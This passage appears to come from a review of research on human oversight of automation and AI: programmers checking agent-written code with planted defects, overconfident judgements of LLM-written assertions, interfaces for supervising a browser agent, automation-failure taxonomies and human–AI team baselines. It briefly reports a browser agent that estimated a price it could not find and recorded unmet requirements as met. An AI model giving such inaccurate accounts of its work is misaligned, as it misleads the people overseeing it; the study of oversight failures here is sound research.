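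In one task, for example, the function had to add up each gym member's charges, subtract refunds and leave out cancelled charges. The defective version ignored refunds. A test with a charge and an equal refund would expose this, because the balance should be zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not expose it.

One participant did not attempt the last silent-defect task, which left 71 to analyse. Dissanayake and colleagues used logs, messages to the agent and, where necessary, video to work out how far each participant got.

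| Stage reached | Tasks | Share of 71 |
|---|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the required one | 65 | 92% |
| Checked a risk specific to the task's requirements | 40 | 56% |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 | 49% |
| Recognised the defect | 30 | 42% |
| Fixed it | 26 | 37% |

Participants fixed two more defects without passing through all of these stages, which brings the total to 28, or 39%.

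In 37 of the 65 tasks where participants made an extra check, the check did not amount to effective oversight. The most common failure came early, with participants in 23 tasks making only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In five more, they tested a plausible risk unrelated to the defect. In another five, they produced output that revealed the defect but did not realise what it meant, and in four they recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it.

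Only 9 of the 43 unfixed defects were in tasks where the participant had produced evidence that revealed the defect. In the first AutoCAMS experiment, by contrast, 11 of the 18 misled students had opened everything they needed. A likely reason is that AutoCAMS training taught the students what to check, so they only had to take in what they saw, while the programmers first had to think of the right test. A tool that suggests tests for each requirement might help the programmers considerably, but it would do little for an operator who already opens the right readings and does not absorb them.

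The two rounds also suggest that how well people checked mattered more than whether they checked. Participants made extra checks in 92% of silent-defect tasks in the first round and 91% in the second, but the share of defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Between rounds they had seen how their first three solutions performed, and one participant said this had made them suspect a trap. They may therefore have done better in the second round than they would in ordinary work, where nobody has just revealed a hidden mistake.

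Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the silent-defect tasks they resolved and 5.8 minutes on those they did not. The time on resolved tasks includes repairing the defect and testing the repair, so the difference does not mean that a longer review would have caught the other defects.

Typing speed, deletions, cursor movement, and heart and breathing measurements did not distinguish resolved from unresolved tasks. Participants spent 62% of the time without typing when they resolved the defect and 43% when they did not, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Overall, participants moved their eyes to a new point less often in resolved tasks, but the 16 people who resolved one defect and missed another did so more often in the task they resolved.

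A visible failure may make people more careful for a while. Participants fixed the silent defect in 12 of 24 tasks that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Those 11 tasks came from six people, so the effect could easily be weaker than it looks.

The overall figure of 39% also depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Participants fixed the missing refunds in 9 of 12 cases, but only 1 of 12 participants fixed a function that was meant to merge overlapping gym classes and wrongly merged back-to-back ones. The study used six short tasks with planted defects, so it is better evidence of where checking fails than of how often programmers miss defects at work.

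### Confidence

A confidence rating records how sure a person is that a decision is correct. If people give percentages, researchers can test their calibration by checking, for example, whether about 80% of the decisions rated at 80% are correct. Most studies use a scale such as 1 to 5, whose points don't correspond to a percentage of correct decisions, so researchers can only test whether people rate their correct decisions higher than their wrong ones.

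In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants were almost as confident when they had missed a silent defect as when they had resolved it. They left a silent defect in place in 43 tasks, and in 34 of those they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence in the first round was 4.30 when they had resolved the defect and 4.12 when they had not. In the second round, after participants had learned how their earlier solutions had done, the averages were 4.22 and 3.94. For the back-to-back classes, which almost everyone got wrong, average confidence was 4.08.

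It worked somewhat better to ask people how thoroughly they had checked. Participants rated their thoroughness at 4.14 when they caught the defect and 3.49 when they missed it. The ratings were informative mainly when compared with the same person's other ratings, because people use the scale differently. Hindsight can also bias the ratings, since someone who has just found a hidden defect has good reason to feel thorough.

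In a larger experiment, Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, asked 86 Python programmers to judge AI-written assertions, lines of code that test whether a function's result has a required property. They measured the programmers' confidence separately for correct and incorrect assertions. One example function was supposed to report whether any two numbers in a list were closer together than a given threshold. The assertion compared only numbers with different values, so it missed pairs of identical numbers, which are the closest possible.

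The programmers judged 74% of correct assertions accurately but only 49% of incorrect ones. Treating an incorrect assertion as the fault to be detected gives a hit rate of 49% and a false-alarm rate of 26%. From these pooled rates, d′ is about 0.6 and the criterion c is about 0.33, so the programmers had trouble telling correct assertions from incorrect ones and leaned towards accepting them when in doubt. They still rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5 for both kinds of assertion.

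Kaufman and Murali showed each programmer some assertions with comments explaining in plain English what they tested, and some without comments. The comments did not improve accuracy overall, and programmers made worse judgements with inaccurate or incomplete comments than with accurate ones. Yet they were more confident when they saw an inaccurate or incomplete comment (4.25) than when they saw none (3.99).

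Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues found a similar rise in confidence when they tried to make a computer-use agent's work easier to check (*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, February 2026). The agent operates a web browser on a person's behalf and keeps a record of its steps. The researchers ran three small studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

In the first, people asked the agent how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of 12 attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six people noticed, but none of them got the right answer.

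The researchers then tested different summaries of the agent's work. People caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the summaries, so the gap is only a rough indication of how much the summary mattered. But people who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process looked reasonable, and a reasonable process can still include an error such as a wrong price.

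For the final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface that listed the requirements and assumptions and linked each one to the evidence in the agent's record. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary record. Half of the answers in each set were wrong.

| | Ordinary record | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements that were correct | 72.9% | 77.1% |
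| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Time to reject a wrong answer correctly | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The published averages imply that people caught the same number of wrong answers with both interfaces. The small gain in accuracy came from two correct answers that people had wrongly rejected with the ordinary record. People who caught an error did so about 40 seconds sooner with the new interface, although this difference is uncertain with so few people. Saving time without missing more errors would be useful. The higher confidence in wrong answers is more worrying, because people who feel sure have less reason to check again.

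The design may have encouraged that confidence. The interface displayed a green tick beside a requirement even when the agent had wrongly recorded it as met. People also tended to check what was easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and to miss errors elsewhere. Confirming that the prices were added correctly can make someone surer of the whole answer even if one of the prices is wrong.

Activity logs, completed checklists and reviewers' confidence are poor substitutes for testing whether reviewers detect known faults. In these experiments, people missed faults even when they were active, had made every necessary check or felt sure of their decision. Logs are much more useful when the faults are known, because researchers can tell which check would have revealed the fault and whether the person failed to make it or failed to understand the result.

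## Performance when the automation works and when it fails

In the AutoCAMS experiment, students with an aid correctly identified about 100% of faults when the aid was right and 57% when it was wrong. The aid was wrong about only one of the 19 faults in that part of the experiment, so their overall average was 98%, compared with 91% for students without an aid. If the aid had been wrong about half of the faults and everyone had behaved as before, the averages would have been about 79% with the aid and 92% without it, and the aid would have appeared to reduce accuracy.

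Average performance across all conditions depends heavily on how many automation failures the experimenter staged. Researchers avoid this problem by reporting routine performance, when the automation works as intended, separately from performance when it fails. A plant manager who knows how often the automation fails in practice can then weight the two figures accordingly to estimate overall performance.

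Measures of performance under failure may need to separate losing an aid from being misled by one, because the effects can differ. Losing the AutoCAMS aids for the last block hurt performance only among students who had used the most automated one, but wrong advice misled students in all three aided groups.

### Combining 18 experiments

More automation usually improves routine performance, but it may also leave operators less able to cope when the automation fails. Researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, after the saying about trees, "the higher they are, the farther they fall". In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues tested it in a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that had each compared at least two degrees of automation.

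Few of these experiments had published effect sizes, so the researchers used ranks. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation, with manual work lowest, and separately by performance. They gave two conditions the same performance rank unless the difference between them was statistically significant.

They then measured the agreement between the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 (opposite orders) to +1 (the same order). If C pairs of conditions are in the same order in both rankings, D pairs are in opposite orders, and T of the N pairs tie on performance,

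τ = (C − D) / √[N(N − T)].

For example, the AutoCAMS experiment had four conditions, which make six pairs. If routine performance was worst with manual work, equal with the two simpler aids and best with the most automated aid, it improves with more automation in five pairs and ties in one. Tau is then 5/√(6 × 5), or 0.91, which is the published value.

Finally, the researchers averaged the correlations across experiments:

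| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload ratings | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The benefit to routine performance is the best supported of the four results. The correlation was positive in 12 of the 16 experiments and negative in only one. For return-to-manual performance, five of nine correlations were negative. The average correlation was significant in a one-sided test for a decline (p = 0.03), but a two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.06.

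The evidence that more automation lowers workload is weaker than the paper suggests. With more automation, workload was lower in six experiments, no different in four and higher in two. The paper gives a p-value of about 0.05, but its test statistic (t = −1.28, from 12 experiments) corresponds to about 0.11. The result for situation awareness is borderline.

The analysis also defined "situation awareness" unusually broadly. Besides answers to questions about the state of the process, it included errors of omission and commission, which the researchers took as signs that people had lost track of what was happening. Return-to-manual performance covered only complete breakdowns, after which people had to work by hand. The figure of −0.34 therefore excludes cases where the automation stays on and gives wrong advice. Any evidence about those cases is mixed into the figure for situation awareness.

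Using ranks has other drawbacks. An experiment with two conditions can produce only −1, 0 or +1, so a small but significant difference counts as much as a large one. If an experiment is too small to detect a real difference, the result counts as a tie.

The correlations also cannot always separate the effect of having an aid from the effect of having a more automated one. The AutoCAMS correlation for situation awareness was −0.71, which would result either if all three aids were equally worse than manual work or if only the most automated aid was worse than the other three conditions. A designer who has already decided to install an aid needs to know which is true.

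Ranks also cannot show the shape of the trade-off. Performance when the automation fails might stay level up to a fairly high degree of automation and then drop, in which case designers could safely automate up to that point. Onnasch and colleagues nevertheless concluded that no degree of automation is clearly best, and that each increase seems to add some risk.

### When automation starts to select actions

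The trade-off looked much stronger in six experiments comparing automation that only analyses information with automation that also selects actions. The correlation with routine performance rose to +0.68, and the correlation with return-to-manual performance fell to −0.90. The proposed explanation is that people remember and understand a situation better when they have chosen the actions themselves. Onnasch and colleagues therefore recommended that operators keep some role in choosing and carrying out actions wherever it matters that they can take over.

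The −0.90 return-to-manual correlation comes from only two of the six experiments, both run by the same three researchers. In one of them, the AutoCAMS experiment, performance declined only when the aid carried out actions as well as recommending them, so the decline came one stage later than the proposed boundary.

Experiments with wrong advice provide better evidence for the boundary. Wrong advice did the most harm when the aid told people what to do, both for Sarter and Schroeder's pilots and for the military decision-makers described earlier. In the 2025 air traffic control experiment, the higher degree of automation also made students slower to resolve missed conflicts, but not significantly less accurate.

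### A test with nuclear crews

Most of the 18 experiments used students, and only three used experts in the task. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), Jamieson and Skraaning questioned whether such data were a suitable basis for designing complex workplaces. They then tested the lumberjack effect on professionals and reported the results in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020).

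Eight licensed crews worked in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear control room, guided by a computerised procedure system. Each crew worked once without automated procedures and once with each of three degrees of automation. In every scenario, the crew tested a set of pressure relief valves, and one stuck open. The crew could stop the leak by closing a second valve on the same line. Later, another disturbance and then an automatic reactor shutdown opened the relief valves again, so the stuck valve kept causing trouble.

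The degree of automation had no significant effect on workload, response time or how well the crews handled the stuck valve. Situation awareness increased with more automation, contrary to the prediction. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that "the lumberjack model has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems".

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues welcomed an experiment with professionals but rejected this conclusion. Their main objection was that the valve had failed, not the procedure system. A proper test would have removed the procedure system or made it suggest wrong steps. If the system keeps working, more automation of the procedures might well help a crew manage a broken valve.

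They also objected that the experiment did not measure routine performance. The lumberjack effect predicts that performance improves in routine conditions and worsens when the automation fails, so a full test requires data from both.

Another objection was that eight crews were too few. With eight crews, a comparison of two conditions has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is larger than about 1.2 standard deviations. In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning replied that they had added data from two more scenarios, which raised the statistical power to 94%, and had still found no effect on response time or task performance. The added data make a large effect on handling the valve less likely, but they don't address the objection that the procedure system never failed.

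The two sides also disagreed about how to measure awareness. After each scenario, the operators rated how important various readings had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with experts' ratings. Wickens and colleagues pointed out that an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the meta-analysis also included many indirect measures of awareness. Both criticisms seem fair, so neither the predicted decline nor the observed increase is well established.

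The operators' opinions fitted the lumberjack effect better than their performance did. With more automation, they reported more trouble working with it and felt more out of the loop. Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight because performance had not suffered. The ratings could reflect unfamiliarity with the new system, but they could also be an early warning of difficulties that did not appear when a single valve stuck.

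*Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, a 2018 set of slides by Jamieson and Skraaning, describes another of their experiments, which did measure routine performance. It tested automated procedures in a French nuclear simulator. Routine work was more efficient with the automated procedures, but performance during failures, awareness and workload did not change. Most participants were engineers working alone rather than professional crews, and they did not have to use the procedure system, so the experiment is not a clear counterexample to the trade-off.

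The slides also list four earlier studies in realistic settings. Only one, a study of air traffic controllers, has a result for return-to-manual performance, and that performance did not depend on the degree of automation. The list shows a routine benefit for Sarter and Schroeder's experiment but leaves the failure columns blank, because the pilots received wrong information and never had to manage without the display. The comparison therefore omits the clearest evidence of a trade-off among professionals.

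*Impact of Automation*, a study by Balfe and colleagues also set in a complex control environment, found that workload was lower with more automation in both normal and disrupted conditions. But a disruption to the process is not necessarily a failure of the automation, so this result raises the same difficulty as the stuck valve.

In the slides, Jamieson and Skraaning question whether anyone can measure the degree of automation in real work at all. Experts had classified six nuclear scenarios as high or low in automation for a 1998 experiment. Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to confirm the classification from records of how often and how long automatic devices had been active, and how often operators had replaced them. They could get almost any classification, depending on the formula. This is a bigger problem for comparing whole workplaces than for comparing versions of one aid, where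 each version does everything the previous one did and more.

### What counts as an automation failure

The stuck valve is hard to classify as a case of working or failed automation. The procedure system worked as designed, but it could not go on to the next step while the valve was open. The designer would see a fault in the plant rather than in the automation, but to the crew the automation was no longer helpful.

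Skraaning and Jamieson took up this problem in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024). They argued that some researchers define automation failure too narrowly, as a fault in the support system alone, and others too broadly, as almost any misunderstanding between people and machines. They proposed these categories:

| Category | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary automation failure | One part of the automation breaks | The controller loses power |
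| Systemic automation failure | The automation runs as built, but its links with other equipment or the situation lead it astray | A faulty sensor feeds it a false reading |
| Human–automation interaction breakdown | The design does not suit the people using it | It enters a mode that the operator cannot see |
| Human or organisational slip | People misuse or misunderstand the automation | Someone switches it off by accident |

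They did not count human and organisational slips as problems caused by automation. They wanted to encourage experiments with more realistic failures, since most experimenters make the automation stop or give a wrong answer for no apparent reason.

The journal published 15 commentaries. Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, argued that operators care about what the automation does for them, so they see any loss of support as an automation failure. Engineers may say that a broken sensor is not part of the automation, but this distinction does not help the operator who has to respond.

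Their main example is MCAS, the software involved in two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. MCAS was supposed to push the nose down when a sensor measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air indicated that the aircraft was close to a stall. In the crashes, the sensor gave a false high reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down as programmed. A definition of automation failure limited to faults inside the software or computer would therefore exclude these crashes.

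The example also shows why testing a failure in isolation can be misleading. According to van Paassen and colleagues, designers and test pilots expected crews to recognise an MCAS failure and follow an existing checklist. But the false reading also triggered a stall warning and corrupted the captain's speed and altitude readings, so the pilots had to diagnose several problems at once. A simulator test in which only MCAS malfunctioned would probably have produced shorter response times and fewer errors than one that began with the sensor failure.

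Other commentators looked beyond the automation. In *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024), Mumaw argued that human factors specialists should concentrate on whether the display shows the crew what the automation is doing, since accidents also happen when the automation performs as designed. Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, supported the idea of systemic failures but recommended measuring how the whole system responds, including all its people and machines.

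Cooke also describes an experiment in which people responded differently to two kinds of failure. It used simulated photography flights like those of Grimm and colleagues. When a display failed, people worked around it by sharing information. When the supposedly artificial team-mate misunderstood them, the only remedy was to keep repeating the request, and many teams gave up and missed the photograph. Some assumed they must be at fault because the AI would know better. The two failures may also have differed in difficulty, so the experiment does not prove that the kind of failure itself matters.

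Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, doubted that researchers need a single definition of automation failure. Automation fails when it falls well short of an expected standard, but someone has to set that standard and decide whether the system includes the people and the organisation. The label can also influence who is blamed. If investigators call a pilot's unfamiliarity with a system a training problem, they may overlook an interface that made the system hard to learn. Chiou suggested allowing several labels for one event, which could still help testers list what might go wrong with new systems.

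Some critics also objected that nobody had shown that operators respond differently to different categories. In their rejoinder, Skraaning and Jamieson accepted that this evidence was missing and said they had begun experiments on systemic failures in nuclear control rooms. They revised the list but resisted making it much broader, because a definition covering every bad outcome would be useless for designing an experiment.

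None of the commentators, however, disputed their complaint about existing experiments. For their commentary, Kanaan and Donmez reviewed research on automated driving and classified the failures in 93 cases. About 88% involved interaction breakdowns, mostly automation entering an unexpected mode, and only two studies used systemic failures. Failure scores from driving simulators are therefore weak evidence about events like the MCAS crashes.

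### One record, three scores

The choice of definition can change a team's published scores even if its behaviour stays the same. Suppose a plant records how a team handled 100 faults:

| Situation | Faults | Handled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| The aid gives correct advice | 80 | 78 |
| A stuck valve halts the aid, which is working as designed | 8 | 6 |
| A broken sensor makes the aid give wrong advice | 8 | 3 |
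| The aid's own software crashes | 4 | 3 |

The team handled 90 of the 100 faults correctly. Its routine and failure scores depend on where the analyst draws the line:

| What counts as an automation failure | Routine score | Failure score |
|---|---|---|
| Only faults inside the aid | 87 of 96 (91%) | 3 of 4 (75%) |
| Crashes and wrong advice, whatever the cause | 84 of 88 (95%) | 6 of 12 (50%) |
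| Any loss of support | 78 of 80 (98%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |

Under the narrowest definition of automation failure, the team does 16 percentage points worse when the automation fails. If wrong advice caused by the sensor also counts as a failure, the gap is 45 points. Someone comparing two plants that define failure differently could easily mistake the effect of the definitions for a difference in skill.

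Wickens and colleagues would count a failure when the procedure system disappears or gives wrong advice, which is close to the middle row. Van Paassen and colleagues would count any loss of support, as in the bottom row. Publishing the first table would let readers apply either definition and see that wrong advice is this team's main weakness, which the 60% in the bottom row partly obscures.

### How often can the aid be wrong?

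Once the routine and failure scores are separate, they can be weighted by how often the automation fails. Let q be the share of faults that the aid diagnoses wrongly. Using the AutoCAMS figures, the percentage of correct diagnoses is

with the aid: 100(1 − q) + 57q

without it: 91(1 − q) + 93q.

The unaided figures are for the same faults as the aided ones. They were 91% for the ordinary faults and 93% for the fault that the aids misdiagnosed.

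| Share of faults the aid gets wrong | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 91% |
| 5% | 97.9% | 91.1% |
| 10% | 95.7% | 91.2% |
| 20% | 91.4% | 91.4% |
| 50% | 78.5% | 92.0% |

The aid raises performance by 9 percentage points when it is right and lowers it by 36 when it is wrong. If q is the fraction of faults on which the aid is wrong, its average benefit falls to zero when 9(1 − q) = 36q, which gives q = 0.2, or one fault in five.

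That break-even threshold is imprecise because the 36-point loss comes from a single fault, which 42 people faced with an aid and 14 without. The 95% confidence interval for the loss is about 8 to 52 points. Even if the 9-point benefit were exact, the threshold could be from about 15% to 50%.

The calculation also assumes that every error costs the same. Suppose an error on a fault that the aid misdiagnoses does k times as much harm as an error on an ordinary fault, perhaps because such faults are unusual and harder to recover from. The break-even point is then

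q = 9/(9 + 36k) = 1/(1 + 4k).

If those errors are ten times as harmful, the aid stops reducing expected harm once it is wrong on 2.4% of faults. If they are a hundred times as harmful, the limit is about 0.25%. An aid can therefore raise the average number of correct diagnoses and still increase expected harm.

The least realistic assumption is that operators behave the same no matter how often the aid is wrong. The 57% comes from people who had just seen 18 correct diagnoses in a row. If the aid were wrong about one fault in five, they would soon notice and probably check its advice more carefully. In the second AutoCAMS experiment, students who had already seen a wrong diagnosis were less likely to follow a later one.

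If this caution raised the share of correct diagnoses from 57% to 80% when the aid was wrong, the aid would improve overall accuracy as long as it was wrong on fewer than about 41% of faults. But cautious operators may also reject some good advice. If their accuracy when the aid was right fell from 100% to 96%, the break-even point would drop back to 28%. To find the actual threshold, an experimenter would have to test separate groups with aids of different reliability and measure each group's accuracy both when the aid was right and when it was wrong.

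## Comparing the team with the person alone and the automation alone

A full evaluation tests the person alone, the automation alone and the team on the same faults. Comparing operators who have an aid with operators who don't can show whether the aid is worth having, but judging the operator's contribution also requires knowing how well the automation would do unsupervised.

### Three baselines

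Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, distinguish augmentation, in which the team does better than the person alone, from synergy, in which it does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. They describe an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews and classify pictures of birds. The AI was right 73% of the time on both tasks. People alone were right on 55% of the reviews and 81% of the birds, and people with the AI were right on 69% and 90%.

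| Baseline | Question it answers | Team's result, reviews | Team's result, birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | Does the AI help the person? | +14 points | +9 points |
| AI alone | Does the person add anything to the AI? | −4 points | +17 points |
| Better of the two | Is it worth combining them? | −4 points | +9 points |

On the reviews, people did much better with the AI than alone, but they would have done better still by accepting all its answers. Comparing the team only with the person alone would not have shown this.

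The right baseline depends on what the comparison is for. If the law requires a person to decide, comparing the team with the person alone shows whether the AI helps. A company deciding whether to keep paying for human review needs to compare the team with the AI alone. Someone free to choose any arrangement should compare the team with whichever performs better alone, and consider whether the gain is worth the cost of running both.

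Automation that can't act by itself can still be scored alone, using the result an operator would get by always following it. In the AutoCAMS experiment, always following the aid would have given the right diagnosis for 18 of 19 faults, or 95%. Students averaged 91% without an aid and 98% with one, so the team did better than either the person or the aid alone, at least with an aid that the experimenters had set up to give one wrong diagnosis.

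The better-of-the-two baseline is easy to miscalculate when operators differ in accuracy. Suppose an aid is right 80% of the time, half of the operators are right 70% of the time alone, and the other half 90%. Replacing only the weaker operators with the aid would give 85%, so a team that scores 83% falls below the baseline. Comparing the aid with the average operator would put the baseline at 80%, and the team would wrongly appear to exceed it.

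Chance also inflates this baseline. If a person and an AI are both right 80% of the time in the long run, and an experiment measures each with a standard error of 4 points, the higher of the two results will average about 82%. A team that is also right 80% of the time would then appear about two points worse than the baseline.

### The joint detection rate

As in the Navy simulation, the team's detection rate is what the automation detects plus what the operator adds from the rest. If the automation detects a share a of faults and the operator detects a share h of those it misses, the rate is

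D = a + (1 − a)h,

and the miss rate is (1 − a)(1 − h).

Suppose the automation detects 95% of faults and an operator working alone detects 80%. If the operator also detects 80% of the faults that the automation misses, the team detects 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8, or 99%. If the operator detects only 40% of the faults that the automation misses, the team detects 97% and misses 30 faults in 1,000 instead of 10. To get back to 99% with the operator still at 40%, engineers would have to reduce the automation's misses from 5% to 1.7%.

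The formula assumes that the operator never cancels a correct detection, so under the formula the team can't detect fewer faults than the automation alone. It can detect fewer than the person alone. If the automation detects 50% of faults and the person alone detects 80%, the team detects fewer faults than the person whenever h is below 60%.

In practice, operators do sometimes reject correct warnings. If they cancel a share k of the automation's correct detections, the rate becomes

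D = a(1 − k) + (1 − a)h.

The team now detects more failures than the automation alone only if k is less than (1 − a)h/a. With a at 95% and h at 40%, the limit is 2.1%. An operator who cancels 5% of correct detections lowers the team's detection rate to about 92%, below the automation's 95%. The limit on cancelling correct detections falls as the automation improves, reaching 0.4% when a is 99%. Many cancellations are useful, however, because they remove false alarms. D does not measure that benefit, which is one reason to compare d′ as well.

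Sometimes the automation can only flag an error, and a person has to correct it. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates this for payment reviews in SNAP, the US food-assistance programme. In one arrangement, people reviewed only the cases that the AI flagged. A second arrangement added ordinary review of the unflagged cases. When the AI flagged 60% of detectable errors instead of 80%, 17 jurisdictions met the target for payment errors under the first arrangement and 25 under the second. When the AI still flagged 80% but reviewers corrected only 60% of the real errors it flagged, the numbers were 17 and 24. Ordinary review can find errors that the AI missed, but in this design nobody rechecks a flagged case after a failed correction.

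### Why operators catch fewer of the automation's misses

The detection rate of a person tested alone, such as 80%, is a valid value for h only if the faults that the automation misses are no harder for the person than other faults. They are often harder, because a faint or unusual symptom is difficult for both software and people to detect.

Here is an invented example in which the automation again detects 95% of faults overall and the person 80%:

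| Type of fault | Share of all faults | Automation detects | Person alone detects | Left by the automation | Of those, person detects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 99% | 90% | 0.8% | 0.72% |
| Hard | 20% | 79% | 40% | 4.2% | 1.68% |
| All | 100% | 95% | 80% | 5.0% | 2.40% |

The last two columns are percentages of all faults. Hard faults are a fifth of the total but 84% of those the automation misses. The person therefore detects 48% (2.4/5.0) of the faults the automation misses, while being no less attentive than before. The team misses 2.6% of all faults, instead of the 1% it would miss if the person's misses were independent of the automation's.

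The correlation between the person's misses and the automation's misses in this example is only about 0.18. This weak correlation causes a proportionally large increase in joint misses because they would be rare if the two sets of misses were independent. An evaluator who looked only at the correlation might dismiss it, so it is better to report the percentage of faults that both missed.

People may also monitor less when automation handles most of the task. In Skitka's experiment, students with an automated aid missed far more of the events it failed to announce than students without it. Both groups faced the same events, so differences in difficulty can't explain the gap.

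A similar comparison can separate the two causes in other cases. Suppose that, in the example above, operators working without the automation detect 48% of the faults that the automation misses, and operators working with it detect 40%. Of the 40-point drop from 80%, 32 points come from the difficulty of the faults and 8 from working with the automation. Reducing the operators' other duties might recover some of the 8 points, but recovering the 32 would take something like an extra sensor that gives operators information the automation doesn't have.

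People may also be especially good at detecting the faults that the automation misses, in which case h will be higher than their overall detection rate. This is a good reason to test h directly, by staging faults that the automation misses while operators are using it.

### How good could a team be?

The joint detection rate leaves out false alarms. Signal detection theory accounts for them and gives an upper limit on how well a person and an aid could perform together.

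Suppose a fault shifts the person's impression by d₁ standard deviations and the aid's reading by d₂. The team adds the two with weights w₁ and w₂. A fault then shifts the total by w₁d₁ + w₂d₂. If the random errors in the two are independent, the standard deviation of the total is √(w₁² + w₂²). The team's d′ is the shift divided by that standard deviation, and it is greatest when the weights are proportional to d₁ and d₂. This gives

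d′ = √(d₁² + d₂²).

A person with a d′ of 2 and an aid with a d′ of 3 could together reach a d′ of 3.6. If signals and non-signals are equally common, the person alone would be right 84% of the time, the aid 93% and the ideal team 96%.

Teaming a person with automation improves detection less if the two tend to make the same errors. For two equally sensitive detectors whose errors have a correlation of ρ, the best possible combined d′ is √(2/(1 + ρ)) times the d′ of either one alone. Two detectors that each have a d′ of 2 could reach 2.8 together if their errors were independent, but only 2.3 if the correlation were 0.5.

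Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, tested how close people using a decision aid come to ideal performance. In three experiments, 113 people decided whether speckled images contained more orange or more blue dots, with a split of about 52% to 48%. The cover story was that they were geologists sorting mineral samples. Each person judged 100 images alone and 100 with an aid that was right 93% of the time, and learned after every image whether they had been correct.

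The researchers compared the results with seven rules for combining two judgements, treating orange as the signal. The third column of this table shows the result of each rule for a person with a d′ of 2 and an aid with a d′ of 3. The last column, calculated from the participants' unaided scores, shows how much better or worse each rule would have done than the participants did across all three experiments.

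| Rule | How the team decides | d′ in the example | Compared with participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal weighting | Adds both readings, giving the better one more weight | 3.61 | +1.00 |
| Equal weighting | Adds both readings with the same weight | 3.54 | +0.92 |
| Ideal criterion shift | Person demands less evidence after a "yes" from the aid and more after a "no", by the best amount | 3.27 | +0.69 |
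| Either one | Reports a signal if the person or the aid does | 3.09 | +0.46 |
| Better one decides | Always follows whichever is more sensitive | 3.00 | +0.29 |
| Probability matching | Follows the aid in 93% of disagreements | 2.90 | +0.11 |
| Coin flip | Settles disagreements at random | 2.42 | −0.27 |

The either-one rule is the joint detection formula with independent misses. In the example, it raises the team's hit rate to 99%, but it ranks only fourth because it also raises the false-alarm rate to 21%, compared with 7% for the aid alone.

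The aid raised participants' d′ by 0.54 on average, and their accuracy from about 84% to about 90%. But the aid alone was right 93% of the time, so most people would have done better by copying its answers. In two of the experiments, the aid displayed a number showing how strong its evidence was, but this helped people no more than a simple "orange" or "blue". Earning and losing points for each answer made no clear difference either.

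Participants' sensitivity was closest to what probability matching predicts, but they don't seem to have used that rule, because their answers leaned towards the aid's much less than it predicts. Bartlett and McCarley think it more likely that people adjusted their criterion in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have. The data fit equally well with an alternative in which each person defers to the aid in a fixed share of disagreements, and that share varies widely from person to person. The difference matters for design because people who shift their criterion override the aid mainly when their own evidence is strong, while people who defer at a fixed rate override it equally often whether their own evidence is strong or weak.

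Later experiments found similar shortfalls. *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024) reports that when people judged faces with an aid, their performance was closest to that of the least efficient rules tested. In *Leaving money on the table* (2025), 127 people did a detection task with aids of different reliability. Their performance fell furthest below the ideal when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest, the conditions in which following the aid would have helped most.

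A team can also come close to the ideal because its aid is poor. Bartlett and McCarley, in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, compared aids that were 60%, 85% and 96% reliable. The related thesis *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (2018) explains that people came closer to the ideal as the aid got worse, because the best way to use a nearly useless aid is to ignore it. For example, a person with a d′ of 2 who ignores the aid achieves 97% of the ideal d′ if the aid is 60% reliable, but only about 50% if it is 96% reliable. The team's actual d′ is 2 in both cases, so reports should always give the actual d′ alongside the percentage of the ideal.

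### Human–AI teams across many experiments

Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. They measured differences in performance with Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

| Comparison | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
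| Team against person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
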